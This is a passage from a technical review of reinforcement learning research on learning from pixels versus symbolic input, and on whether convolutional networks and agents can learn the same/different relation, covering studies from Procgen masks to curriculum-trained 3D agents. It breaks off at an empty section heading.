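A single model predicting regret from the theoretical measures, fitted to all games and both inputs, accounted for only about 9% of the variation in regret (R² ≈ 0.09). Separate models for the two inputs had an R² of 0.3 for images and 0.6 for vectors. Most of the measures were significant predictors for the vector agent, but none were for the image agent. This suggests that a vector agent struggles roughly where theory predicts, while an image agent has some other difficulty that the theory does not measure.

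The single model's R² is very low partly because its one coefficient for the input gives images the same effect on regret in every game. In these data, images add regret in some games and remove it in others. Fitting each game separately raised R² to 0.96 for frozen lake, 0.92 for breakout, 0.67 for freeway and 0.42 for the simple grid. These models have more coefficients per result, which raises R² by itself. Frozen lake has six variants and two inputs, so its five coefficients are probably fitted to only 12 results.

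In Freeway, the input was the only significant predictor of regret, the reward lost during training. In Frozen Lake, it was not a significant predictor, and regret was high with both inputs, even though the two DQN agents scored 0.98 and 0.00. Whether the input matters in Frozen Lake therefore depends on whether one measures regret or the score the agent reaches.

The study covers four kinds of game and mostly one algorithm, and the games need only simple relations, such as relative position. An agent in freeway has to know whether a car is about to reach its own column, and an agent in breakout has to keep the paddle under the ball. The vector agent had the coordinates needed to compute relative position but still did worse than the image agent in breakout.

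### Replacing the picture with a mask

In an earlier study, *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only image-shaped inputs, so they could keep the same network, with 15 convolutional layers, in every condition. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen video games, in which a program generates the levels, and tested them on levels they had not played.

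Each agent received the original frame, a figure-ground mask or a semantic mask. The figure-ground mask broadly marks each pixel as object or background. The semantic mask gives each type of thing (player, enemy, wall and so on) its own label and keeps that label from frame to frame.

Their tool, the Learning Challenge Diagnosticator, turns the results into two scores for each game. The perceptual score φ starts from A, the area under the curve of reward on unseen levels over the course of training, which rises if the agent learns faster or ends up better. It averages the relative gains from the two masks:

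φ = ½ × [ (A_figure-ground − A_frame) / A_frame + (A_semantic − A_frame) / A_frame ].

The reinforcement learning score ψ measures how much an agent's performance suffers when rewards become unreliable. The game gives each reward only with probability p and multiplies it by 1/p to compensate. The expected reward stays the same, and Govindarajan and colleagues prove that the value of every action does too, so the best policy doesn't change. All agents in this part received semantic masks so that perception would not affect the measurement. ψ is the average absolute change in A between consecutive values of p, which are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

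Finally, they rescale both scores from 0 for the lowest of the 16 Procgen games to 1 for the highest, so "easy" means easy compared with the other games.

| | Easy reinforcement learning | Hard reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy perception | Fruitbot, Jumper, Miner, Heist, Chaser, Bossfight | Bigfish, Leaper |
| Hard perception | Caveflyer, Dodgeball, Plunder, Coinrun, Ninja, Climber, Starpilot | Maze |

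Half of the games become much easier for PPO when the input already specifies which objects are where. The scores correlated significantly with those from a newer algorithm, phasic policy gradient (PPG), so the classification is not specific to PPO.

Two of the games involve matching, and their masks add information beyond cleaner shapes. In Plunder, the agent has to shoot the ships that look like a cue ship on the screen. Govindarajan and colleagues describe this as a same/different problem, which is difficult for neural networks. But their masks give the cue ship and the ships to be shot one label and the friendly ships another, so the network doesn't have to compare ships, only learn which label to fire at. Plunder's high perceptual score therefore reflects the benefit of both cleaner objects and a relation computed in advance.

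In Heist, the agent collects keys and opens the matching locks. The masks give each key the same label as its lock, yet Heist is classed as perceptually easy. This is probably because a key and its lock already share a colour in the original frame, as in the coloured version of Box-World, so the label adds little information.

### A front end that learned objects from motion

Hand-made masks require access to the game's code. As a substitute, Govindarajan and colleagues trained a visual front end without rewards. One network estimates the motion between two successive frames, a second encodes the contents of the first frame, and a third uses both to warp the first frame into the next. For the warp to work well, the second network has to group pixels that move together, which usually means separating objects. They trained the front end on 14,000 videos from the seven Procgen games with steady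 motion, then froze it and trained agents on its output.

As expected from the classification, the front end helped significantly more in the perceptually hard games than in the easy ones, and its benefit correlated with φ at 0.79 across the seven games. But results varied widely within each group. Among the hard games, performance rose by 29 per cent in Starpilot, 71 per cent in Dodgeball and 3,365 per cent in Climber, where the agent given plain frames must have scored close to nothing. Among the easy games, it rose by 8 per cent in Chaser and 38 per cent in Bigfish and fell by 40 per cent in Bossfight and 118 per cent in Leaper, which depends on recognising colours that the front end doesn't preserve. The claim that the front end helps only in hard games therefore holds for the group averages but not for every game, and seven games is a small sample.

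They also tried features from CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The features didn't help agents learn better policies or learn them faster, although CLIP was among the best encoders for recognising photographs.

The gains from a better input and a better algorithm don't simply add up either. Govindarajan and colleagues found that combining semantic masks with PPG produced a larger gain than the sum of the gains from each alone in six games, including Maze, Leaper and Bigfish, but not in the other ten. The size of the representation gap in a game therefore depends on the algorithm used to measure it. In Heist, the key-and-lock game, extra training rewards for picking up keys and opening locks raised performance even though the agents' input didn't change.

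### One puzzle with many pictures

Changing a mask changes how much interpretation the input needs, but not how many ways the same state can look. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of ways. The task is the 8-tile puzzle, in which the player slides tiles into the gap on a 3 × 3 board until they are in order. It has 181,440 solvable arrangements. Each tile shows a patch of a photograph instead of a number. Before training, the program draws a pool of photographs from ImageNet, and each episode uses one at random. The moves, rules and rewards are the same whatever the pool size.

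The reward is dense. Each legal move gets a penalty proportional to how far the tiles are from their home positions, an illegal move gets a penalty of 1, and solving the puzzle gets a reward of 1. Because agents get feedback at every step, exploration is much less of a problem than in a game that gives a reward only at the end.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DreamerV3. SAC learns from a large store of past play and is rewarded for keeping its actions varied. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will happen next and trains its policy on play simulated by that model. As a baseline, they also gave each algorithm the arrangement itself as a one-hot code. The table shows how many steps, in millions, the agents needed to reach 80 per cent success, with a limit of 10 million.

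| Input | PPO | SAC | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 photograph | 1.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 photographs | 7.80 | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| 10 photographs | 9.73 | 1.65 or 2.03 | 1.44 |
| 20 photographs | not reached | 4.52 | 3.96 |
| 30 photographs | not run | 9.23 | 5.84 |
| 50 photographs | not run | not reached | 6.62 |

The paper gives both figures for SAC with ten photographs. Runs that missed the target seem to be counted as 10 million steps, so figures close to 10 million are too low. For instance, PPO with ten photographs ended training with an average success rate of 47 per cent.

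With one photograph, SAC and DreamerV3 needed about half as many steps as with the one-hot code. A single photograph is in effect another code for the arrangement, because each of the nine patches always looks the same. de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the networks, since the one-hot agents had dense encoders and settings not tuned for them. On a 4 × 4 board, SAC needed fewer steps with the one-hot code than with one photograph (5.09 million against 8.14 million), but DreamerV3 still needed fewer with the photograph (2.26 million against 3.68 million).

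The gap grows with the number of pictures. PPO needed 2.6 times as many steps with one photograph as with the code, and about 12 times as many with five. DreamerV3 was the least affected, but with 100 photographs its final success rate was 29 per cent, and in preliminary runs with 10,000 or more it learned no useful policy. Unlike the agents in the block-MDP guarantees, these agents have to find a decoder through reward, and for them learning gets much harder with each added picture.

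To check that the encoder was the bottleneck, de Oliveira and colleagues froze each trained encoder and fitted a linear classifier to predict the arrangement from its features. For SAC, the classifier was 100 per cent accurate with one photograph, 98 per cent with five and 56 per cent with fifty. Across all agents and pool sizes, accuracy and the number of steps to success correlated at −0.81. This correlation doesn't establish that poor features slow learning, since an agent that fails at the task also collects less varied experience for its encoder to learn from.

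### Photographs the agent has never met

With every method, trained agents had a success rate close to zero on new photographs, even after training on 100 photographs. The few successes probably came from puzzles that happened to start almost solved.

Two tiles belong side by side if the picture continues across their shared edge. This abstract relation holds for any photograph, so a person can solve the puzzle with an unfamiliar one. An agent trained on a fixed pool can instead take a shortcut and memorise the home position of every patch, which produces the right moves in training without learning the relation. Ten photographs have 90 patches to memorise, and 100 have 900. The growth in training cost and the failure on new photographs both fit this account, and de Oliveira and colleagues also conclude that the agents memorised patterns. Larger pools might eventually make memorising harder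 than learning the relation, but the algorithms failed before they reached that point.

### Extra training objectives

Many researchers have tried to improve encoders by adding an auxiliary loss, a second training objective alongside the reward. When de Oliveira and colleagues combined SAC with several of these losses, most made things worse. With ten photographs, CURL, which trains the encoder to recognise two altered copies of the same observation, took 5.24 million steps to reach the target, more than twice as many as plain SAC. Three other methods never reached it: one that predicts its own future features, one that predicts the next features and the reward, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses the image and reconstructs it.

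The best addition was RAD, which has no auxiliary loss and instead alters the training images, here by shuffling the colour channels and sometimes converting the picture to grey. It reduced the training needed to 0.82 million steps. SAC with RAD beat DreamerV3 at every pool size up to ten, although the paper describes DreamerV3 as ahead of all SAC variants.

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) has a learned version of bisimulation as its objective, training the encoder so that the distance between two observations reflects the difference in their rewards and in what happens next. In principle this should suit the puzzle well, since the same arrangement in two photographs has identical rewards and consequences. De Oliveira and colleagues propose that DBC fails because identical arrangements look so different from one episode to the next. Bisimulation is meant to merge such observations, so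 a more likely explanation is that DBC has to learn its distances from the same features it is trying to improve. It is also unclear how badly DBC did. With ten photographs, one table in the paper gives 2.13 million steps, about the same as plain SAC, while another gives a final success rate of 2 per cent.

Each of these methods ran five times with its standard settings, so careful tuning could change the ranking. CURL, for example, used colour changes instead of the random cropping it was designed for.

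### Robots that learn from a camera

CURL comes from work on simulated robots, where it was the basis for a claim that the representation gap had almost closed. Laskin, Srinivas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Can RL from pixels be as efficient as RL from state?* that a coordinate vector is only a representation people have crafted from visible information, so an agent should be able to learn an equally good one if the image shows everything that matters. They tested this on the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies have to stand, walk or balance.

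CURL randomly crops a short stack of frames in two ways. It trains the encoder to give the two crops similar features and to give other stacks different ones, while SAC trains on the same encoder. Laskin and colleagues report that CURL was the first image-based method to nearly match the data efficiency of SAC with the state vector on this benchmark. They soon found that RAD, which used random cropping without the contrastive objective, matched the state agents and sometimes beat them. They attribute this to RAD optimising only the reward, which is what the benchmark measures. They also warn that RAD depends on a steady reward, so a contrastive objective may suit tasks with rare rewards better.

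The state agents in that comparison were trained without augmentation. In the same article, Laskin and colleagues report that multiplying state vectors by random factors, a form of augmentation, gave state agents the best results on another set of control tasks. The image agents had therefore caught up with a baseline that could still be improved.

More recent work supports a similar conclusion for final performance and gives a clearer account of the resources required. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on four simulated bodies, which were a hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The state vectors contain 11 to 76 numbers. The image policy gets the last three colour frames, at 84 × 84 pixels, from a camera that follows the robot.

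The method mainly aims to avoid the large amount of memory needed to render pictures for thousands of simulated robots. It renders 64 robots and gives each one several copies that simulate only the physics. The policy chooses actions from the pictures, each copy tries a randomly altered version of those actions, and the policy then moves towards the alterations that earned more reward. Training took about 10 gigabytes of memory, compared with an estimated 48 or more for PPO with 4,096 rendered robots.

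With identical settings apart from the added convolutional encoder, the image and state policies reached similar final rewards, but the image policies took two to four times as many iterations. Two details of the set-up helped the image policies. You et al. first tuned the settings on state vectors. More importantly, the critic, the network that estimates values during training, always received the full state. Only the policy worked from images, so these are not strictly pixel agents. The result shows that a network can learn to act from images when a critic with access to the full state evaluates its actions.

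They also describe a case in which the hand-made input was worse. A humanoid robot had to jump over hurdles, and the usual low-dimensional input for such tasks is a map of the height of the ground nearby. Training on this map was harder than training on images because the map covers only a small area, whereas a camera shows hurdles further ahead.

### How much of the gap comes from the network

*V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the images and changed the network. They found that the standard convolutional network for visual control trains unstably, with many units that stop responding, features that become alike, and weights that keep growing. Their replacement adds normalisation layers, a penalty on large weights, and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single value. It has 5.0 million weights, compared with 7.2 million in the standard network. Using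 the same settings for all 29 control tasks, it matched or beat the best earlier image-based methods.

On three tasks in which a simulated hand earns a reward only for success, such as opening a door, the new network solved or nearly solved all of them within a million frames. DrM, an earlier method, learned nothing useful in the same number of frames, even though it also received the robot's state vector. The better network more than made up for the poorer input. No single component explains the improvement, since removing any one of them lowered the average score from 0.549 to between 0.49 and 0.53, which is within the margin of error.

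Kim and colleagues did not train any agents on state, so their results can't establish that agents trained on images perform as well as agents trained on state. Their agents did not reach full success on the seven hardest tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and the researchers write that closing the gap with state-based performance will take progress in algorithms as well as architecture.

### Whether control tasks need an abstract relation

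The tasks in which image policies match state policies mostly involve walking and running. In the four tasks of You and colleagues, the reward depends on how fast the robot moves forward and, for most of the bodies, on its height and posture. The image policy has to estimate joint angles and speeds, and it always sees the same body from the same kind of camera. Making these estimates is demanding, but the tasks don't require the agent to recognise a relation between things whose appearance changes.

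Manipulation comes closer, because hammering a nail or inserting a peg requires using the position of one object relative to another. Kim and colleagues' agents learned several such tasks from images. One task in You and colleagues' second set, turning a cube in the hand to a target orientation, also involves a comparison. But the hammer, the nail and the cube look the same in training and testing, so an agent can succeed by learning where those particular objects are. Testing whether it has learned a relation that holds whatever the objects look like would require replacing them with new ones, as the sliding puzzle test did with new photographs.

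## Same or different: the most studied relation

Researchers have most often used the relation "same or different" to test networks on unfamiliar objects, usually without reinforcement learning. The network receives a picture of two shapes and learns to tell whether they match. Every training picture comes with the correct answer, so the network doesn't have to explore or work out which action earned a reward. A failure therefore points to the network or to the way it learns from images. An agent that learns from pixels can fail for the same reasons, and it also has to learn from reward.

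This relation is a clean test because it doesn't depend on any particular appearance. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it is the simplest question about an image "that has nothing to do with its features." Two blue triangles are the same and so are two red circles, so detecting blue or triangles isn't enough to answer it. Ricci, Cadène and Serre (2020), in *Same-different conceptualization*, contrast this with image classification, in which a network links particular collections of features to fixed labels. Convolutional networks were designed for classification, according to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*.

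Many animals can learn the same-different relation. In an experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik, newborn ducklings imprinted on sameness from a single example. Bees, rats, pigeons and monkeys can learn the relation through training, and several species can then apply it to objects they have never seen. The skill is much more developed in humans and chimpanzees than in other species, so a bee's version may be narrower than ours.

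### Twenty-three puzzles

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011, consists of 23 puzzles. In each, pictures of closed black curves on a white background fall into two groups according to a rule the learner has to discover. In problem 1, the rule is whether two shapes are identical apart from their position. In problem 9, it is whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. People learn most of the rules from twenty examples or fewer.

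Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks on every puzzle, with a million training images per puzzle. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers and one of three filter sizes. They learned many of the spatial puzzles well, such as those about "inside" or "touching", and the choice of network changed the final accuracy by less than 10 per cent. They did worse on the same/different puzzles, where deeper networks had a clear advantage, and on some of these even the best network was barely more accurate than guessing.

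One of the hardest was problem 20, in which one shape is the mirror image of the other across the line midway between them. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) report in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* that people needed about six examples on average to learn this rule, while the best network was still near chance after a million. But people had years of visual experience before the test, and these networks started from random weights, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of learning.

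The puzzles also use different pictures, so a same/different puzzle could be hard because of its shapes and not its rule. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second test, called PSVRT, that uses the same pictures for both kinds of question. A program places two small squares, each filled with a random pattern of two-valued pixels, on a blank background. One network has to decide whether the squares are arranged horizontally or vertically, and another whether their patterns are identical. The number of squares, their size and the size of the area they can occupy can all vary.

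In each condition, Kim and colleagues trained the network ten times from different random weights, using 20 million images per run. Every run learned the spatial rule almost at once and reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy. With the same/different rule, accuracy either jumped suddenly from 50 per cent or stayed there. When the area was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs never did better than guessing. Wider or deeper networks were more accurate when they learned the rule, but more of their runs failed to learn it.

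The size of the squares made no visible difference. A 3 × 3 square has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns and a 7 × 7 square has 2⁴⁹, more than 500 trillion, so the network can't have been memorising patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that it learns "subtraction templates", filters with a positive region and a negative one, so that two identical patches cancel out. Each template works for any pattern but only for one offset between the squares. Two 4 × 4 squares have about 2,800 possible offsets in an area 30 pixels wide and about 125,000 in one 180 pixels wide. The network would then have a detector for each arrangement, much as the network with one-hot colours had one for each colour.

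This explanation doesn't fit all the results. A template should work just as well with more than two squares, but accuracy also fell as the number of squares grew. Ricci, Cadène and Serre write that it is unclear how convolutional networks represent this limited form of sameness, and that the hypothesis still needs a direct test.

### Separating the objects first

In their last experiment, Kim and colleagues split each picture into two, with one square in each, and passed both through identical copies of the convolutional layers before dense layers compared the results. The squares kept their original positions, which varied as much as before. The network learned the same/different rule within 5 million images at every size of area. Because its designers had already separated the objects, the input was a step towards an object list.

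A relation network, which compares every pair of positions in the output of its convolutional layers, gained much less. Each position may cover a piece of background or half a shape rather than a whole object. On the squares, the network had the same trouble as an ordinary one, and at the largest size it never learned.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the relation network could apply the rule to a new object. They trained it on pictures of two items, each with one of two shapes and one of six colours, but left out one combination, such as the cyan square. Accuracy rose to about 90 per cent on the training pictures but stayed at chance on pictures containing the left-out item, even though the network had seen its colour and shape separately, in cyan circles and green squares.

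### Deeper networks and unfamiliar shapes

The networks in these experiments were small by later standards. Other researchers had cited the result as evidence that feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, cannot learn same/different, so Funke and colleagues re-examined it in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). They solved the same puzzles with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

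Same-different puzzles remained harder than spatial ones even for deeper networks. In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) trained networks with 18, 50 and 152 layers on all 23 puzzles, using between 500 and 120,000 examples. The 50-layer network needed 500 examples for seven spatial puzzles but 120,000 for one that asks whether a shape is a moved, resized or rotated copy of another. Adding an attention layer, which lets the network weight some positions or features more heavily than others, helped most on the hardest puzzles.

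One same/different puzzle, problem 15, was as easy as the spatial ones. In it, the network has to tell whether four shapes are identical. Vaishnav and colleagues suspect that the network judges the arrangement instead of comparing the shapes, because identical shapes are arranged in a square and differing shapes in a trapezoid.

Good accuracy on new pictures from the same generator can't rule out shortcuts like this. *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2021) therefore kept the rule of problem 1 but changed how the shapes look, and found that accuracy could fall to chance even when the new pictures differed only subtly from the training ones. The fuller version, *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), reports six sets of simulations.

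Puebla and Bowers made nine new sets of pictures. Some contained irregular or regular polygons, much like the original curves. Others had thicker outlines, outlines in a random colour, shapes filled with black, arrows, or bent lines made from open squares. They took networks already trained to classify photographs or sketches, trained them further on 28,000 pictures from problem 1, and tested them on 5,600 pictures from each set.

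Each network's score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen "same" picture higher than a randomly chosen "different" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. All the networks scored above 0.9 on new pictures from problem 1. The best version of ResNet-50 scored above 0.8 on the polygons and open outlines, which looked most like the training pictures. It scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the thicker outlines, and 0.7 or less on the coloured outlines, filled shapes, bent lines and arrows. A network that had learned the relation would not do worse just because the outlines were coloured.

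More varied training helped, but unevenly. When Puebla and Bowers trained networks on nine of the ten sets and tested them on the tenth, scores rose on most sets, but every network still did poorly on the bent lines. Then they trained networks on all ten sets and on a second task, judging which shape was further right, and tested them on four new kinds of shape. All the networks were almost perfect at the left/right task on the new shapes, but at same/different they reached only 0.7 to 0.8 on rectangles and less on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The connected squares differ by only one added horizontal stroke from the bent lines the networks had trained on.

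On most of these new shapes, the networks erred by giving high "same" scores to pairs that differed. Part of the problem may be that the differences are small. In the original puzzle, two different shapes are unrelated random curves, while in the hardest sets they have the same parts with one end flipped. A network could have learned a coarse version of sameness that ignores such details. That would explain the errors on arrows and bent lines, but not the low scores for coloured outlines and filled shapes after training on problem 1 alone.

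Separating the objects in advance, as Kim and colleagues had done, was not enough either. Puebla and Bowers trained such a network on irregular polygons, and it still did poorly on the bent lines and on shapes whose parts had been scrambled. Training on all ten sets raised its score on connected squares from poor to excellent, but it still did not generalise to every new kind of shape. Kim and colleagues had tested how easily the network learned the rule, but not whether the rule carried over to a different kind of object. Similarly, an agent with an object list has its objects already separated, but its comparison may still fail for a kind of object it has not met.

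### The same networks with a different training method

These results led some researchers to doubt the architecture. In Nautilus, Puebla called it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem without an additional mechanism. Funke agreed that the networks had not generalised the concept but advised caution about claiming that convolutional networks in general can't learn it.

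*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim by changing only the training method. The study used the network designs from Kim and colleagues' first experiment, with two, four and six convolutional layers, and the ten sets of pictures from Puebla and Bowers. Each network started from random weights.

In ordinary training, the network has one set of weights and learns to reduce its error on all pictures together. Gupta and colleagues compared this with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a set of starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly. Training proceeds in episodes, each with one kind of shape:

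1. The network receives a support set of 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled pictures, half of them "same" and half "different".
2. It takes a gradient step on these pictures, which changes the starting weights θ to φ = θ − α∇L_support(θ), where L_support is the error on the support set and α is the step size.
3. It classifies three other pictures of the same kind, the query set, with the adapted weights φ.
4. The method then adjusts θ so that the error on the query set after the step in (2) would have been smaller.

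Ordinary training lowers the network's error on the examples it is trained on, whereas this method rewards learning from some examples in a way that helps with others. The angles of one polygon don't help with the next pair, so the training favours features that carry over between episodes, and sameness is the feature all episodes share.

Gupta and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes for each of the ten kinds of shape, which comes to roughly 100,000 pictures. The conventionally trained networks received the same pictures, without the division into episodes. Averaged over ten runs, their accuracy was almost exactly 50 per cent at all three depths, even on the kinds of shape they had trained on, except that the two-layer network reached 99 per cent on the scrambled shapes and 80 per cent on the bent lines. With meta-learning, the two-layer network was at chance on most kinds of shape, but the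 six-layer network was nearly perfect on all ten.

Next, they trained the six-layer network with one kind of shape left out and tested it on that kind. Its accuracy was about 95 per cent or more on seven of the ten kinds, but lower on arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes. It did worst on bent lines but was still consistently better than chance, whereas the much larger ResNets of Puebla and Bowers had been at chance on them.

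These figures weaken the claim that convolutional networks can't represent the relation. The architecture that failed under ordinary training does have weights that solve the task, and 100,000 pictures are enough to find them, so the problem was in learning. Kim and colleagues had argued that same/different problems quickly exceed the capacity of feedforward networks, but at least for these pictures they don't.

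The result of Gupta and colleagues is not strictly zero-shot, though, because a meta-trained network adapts to a new kind of shape with a few labelled pictures before its test. The networks of Puebla and Bowers had to classify new kinds of shape with no further training, so the two results are not directly comparable. Gupta and colleagues showed that one set of starting weights needs only a small update to work well on most kinds of shape, which is weaker than showing that a single network recognises sameness in all of them. They also didn't use PSVRT, so it is unknown whether meta-learning removes the difficulty with large areas and many possible offsets.

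Pretraining is another route besides meta-learning. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) examines whether standard networks can generalise the relation without a purpose-built architecture, and Gupta and colleagues cite it as evidence that large models pretrained on photographs have begun to do so.

### An agent that chooses where to look

A pixel agent faces a harder version of the problem because it has to learn the relation from reward and often has to find the evidence first. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2025) simulated such a task in a 3 × 4 metre room with two objects side by side, 1.2 metres apart. The agent sees 512 × 512 pixel images from one camera and moves around until it answers "same" or "different".

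The objects come from a set of twelve block shapes with three levels of complexity. Two objects are the same if they have the same geometry, even if one is rotated. The rotation between them is 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The task copies an earlier experiment by Solbach and Tsotsos in a real room, where people answered correctly 93.8 per cent of the time. On average, they took 47.5 seconds, walked 16.6 metres and made more than 90 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per decision.

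The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, so guessing earns 0 on average. It also loses 0.01 for looking at neither object or choosing a place outside the room. It gets no other signal.

Solbach and Tsotsos made seven versions of the task that differ in how the agent moves. In the continuous version, the agent can move and turn freely. They estimate that this gives more than 500 million states even if each move is limited to 5 centimetres and each turn to 5 degrees. In the other six, the agent picks from 6, 12, 24, 48, 72 or 96 fixed viewpoints and points the camera at one of the two objects, which gives between 12 and 192 states.

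The agent first trained with PPO on trials in random order. It reached 94.1 per cent accuracy on the version with 6 viewpoints, but only about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, with 12 to 96 viewpoints. In the continuous version, accuracy was 0 per cent because the agent often gave no answer.

They then tried imitation, using 791 recorded human trials. Behavioural cloning trains the agent to copy the action a person took in each situation. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the human's, and rewards the agent when the network mistakes its behaviour for the human's. Neither method succeeded in any attempt. With behavioural cloning, the reward stayed around 0 for 12 million episodes, about what guessing would earn.

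Solbach and Tsotsos blame the mismatch between the human recordings and the simulation. People moved continuously, but the agent could only jump between fixed viewpoints, so each human fixation had to be assigned to the nearest viewpoint and the movement in between was lost. GAIL's poor result may have a simpler cause, since the paper lists a learning rate of 128 for the second network. That is probably a misprint, but a network trained at that rate could not have learned anything.

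### A curriculum ordered by human difficulty

Training succeeded with a curriculum, a sequence of lessons that starts with easy cases. Solbach and Tsotsos used two, each with 13 lessons and PPO as the learning algorithm. The naive one goes from easy to hard objects and, within each level, from a rotation of 0 degrees to 90 and then 180. The other is based on how accurate people had been on each kind of trial. Its lessons for easy objects are the same, but for medium and hard objects it begins with 90 degrees. The paper's text and table differ on whether 0 or 180 degrees comes next.

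The table shows the accuracy of each method, in per cent.

| Viewpoints | PPO, random order | PPO, naive curriculum | PPO, human-based curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.1 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| 12 | about 50 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| 24 | about 50 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| 48 | about 50 | 0 | 78.6 |
| 72 | about 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 96 | about 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Continuous | 0 | not given | 0 |

With 12 viewpoints, the agent performed at chance without a curriculum but was more accurate than people when trained with either curriculum. The curricula changed only the order of the trials and kept the same images, network and reward.

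The human-based order has a smaller effect than using a curriculum at all. At 6, 12 and 24 viewpoints the human-based and naive curricula differ by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the paper gives no spread between runs. With 12 viewpoints, the agent trained on the human-based order needed fewer looks, 5.1 against 10.6. The main evidence for that order comes from the version with 48 viewpoints, where the agent trained on it reached 78.6 per cent and the one trained on the naive curriculum failed. The captions of the two result charts swap the curricula, presumably by mistake, since the rest of the paper agrees with the text.

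### Failed runs

Solbach and Tsotsos trained each configuration 12 times, but their accuracy figures exclude models that didn't learn the task because of unlucky starting weights or catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of something a network had learned. They don't report how many models they excluded. The 98.1 per cent figure therefore covers only agents that learned the task, so it isn't the accuracy to expect from a single training run.

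Training sometimes failed even in the simplest version. In one run with 6 viewpoints and the naive curriculum, the reward levelled off at about 14 million episodes and dropped to zero at 18 million. The best of the 12 attempts reached an average reward of 0.78. Without penalties, that corresponds to 89 per cent correct answers, less than the reported average of 95.9 per cent. Random exploration during training might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

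Kim and colleagues handled the same problem better in 2018 by reporting both the accuracy of the runs that learned and the number of runs that never did. Without the second figure, their networks would have looked much better at comparing squares in large areas than they were.

### The view that shows both objects

All the successfully trained agents relied on a few viewpoints where pointing the camera at one object also brought the other into the frame, so they could compare the two in one image. The best agent with 12 viewpoints chose a single such viewpoint in 44.5 per cent of its decisions. People moved between many viewpoints and often looked at one object at a time, so they had to remember the first while they examined the second.

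This is a sensible solution for an agent without memory, as in the published settings. If each image showed only one object, the task would be a POMDP, and an agent that acts on the current image alone could do no better than guess. The agent that learned the task had to find a view that showed both objects, as in an ordinary same/different picture. Agents also often requested the same view more than once, which gave them no new information.

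The need to find such a view may explain why more viewpoints made the task harder. If each combination of a viewpoint and an object is one action and the two answers are two more, an agent that acts at random looks 6 times on average before it answers when there are 6 viewpoints, and 96 times when there are 96. It can learn something useful about the objects from the reward for its answer only if its last picture happened to show both.

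The early lessons probably help because they make the comparison simple. When two easy objects have the same orientation, a matching pair looks nearly identical from a good viewpoint, so an agent that answers from there soon earns more reward than one that guesses. The agent can learn where to look before it has to handle rotation. The lessons don't reduce the number of actions, which may explain why both curricula failed at 72 and 96 viewpoints.

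### Pixels, exploration and the missing control

In Solbach and Tsotsos's experiment, a PPO agent that guessed with 12 or 24 viewpoints learned from the same camera images once the trials came in a better order. The images therefore contained the information the agent needed, and its network could use it, which limits how much of the failure the pixels can explain. Much of the trouble lay in exploration and optimisation. A change of training also let the meta-trained networks learn the relation, though their architecture had appeared unable to. Solbach and Tsotsos didn't train an agent on symbolic input, so their experiment can't measure a representation gap.

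Even so, having to learn the comparison from pixels may be what made exploration so hard, because the agent couldn't tell a good viewpoint from a bad one until it could compare the objects. An agent that received the type and orientation of each visible object might have learned to answer with 12 viewpoints in random order. A fair control would keep the viewpoints and list only the objects in the current frame, so that the agent would still have to find a view with both. If this agent also failed, exploration would be the cause. If it succeeded, the difference between the two agents would measure how much harder the task is when the agent must also learn to recognize the objects from pixels.

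The study also doesn't establish whether the agents learned an abstract relation, because Solbach and Tsotsos don't report a test on shapes that were absent from training. Twelve shapes form only 144 ordered pairs, and with three rotations there are 432 combinations to learn from a few favoured viewpoints. An agent could memorise their appearance, as the sliding-puzzle agents apparently memorised their photographs. Testing agents on shapes left out of training, as Puebla and Bowers did with whole families of shapes, would distinguish memorisation from learning the relation.

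## Why reward and convolution seldom produce relational features

Solbach and Tsotsos's agent had camera images that contained the answer, but it performed at chance until its trials came in a better order. Researchers have proposed several causes for such failures. Convolution compares only nearby pixels, the layer after the convolutions has too many weights, and the reward carries little information. An agent with poor features also collects poor data, and its training objective may favour features that ignore the relation. All of these can act at once in an ordinary pixel agent, so the most useful experiments change one and hold the rest fixed.

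### How much of the image one unit covers

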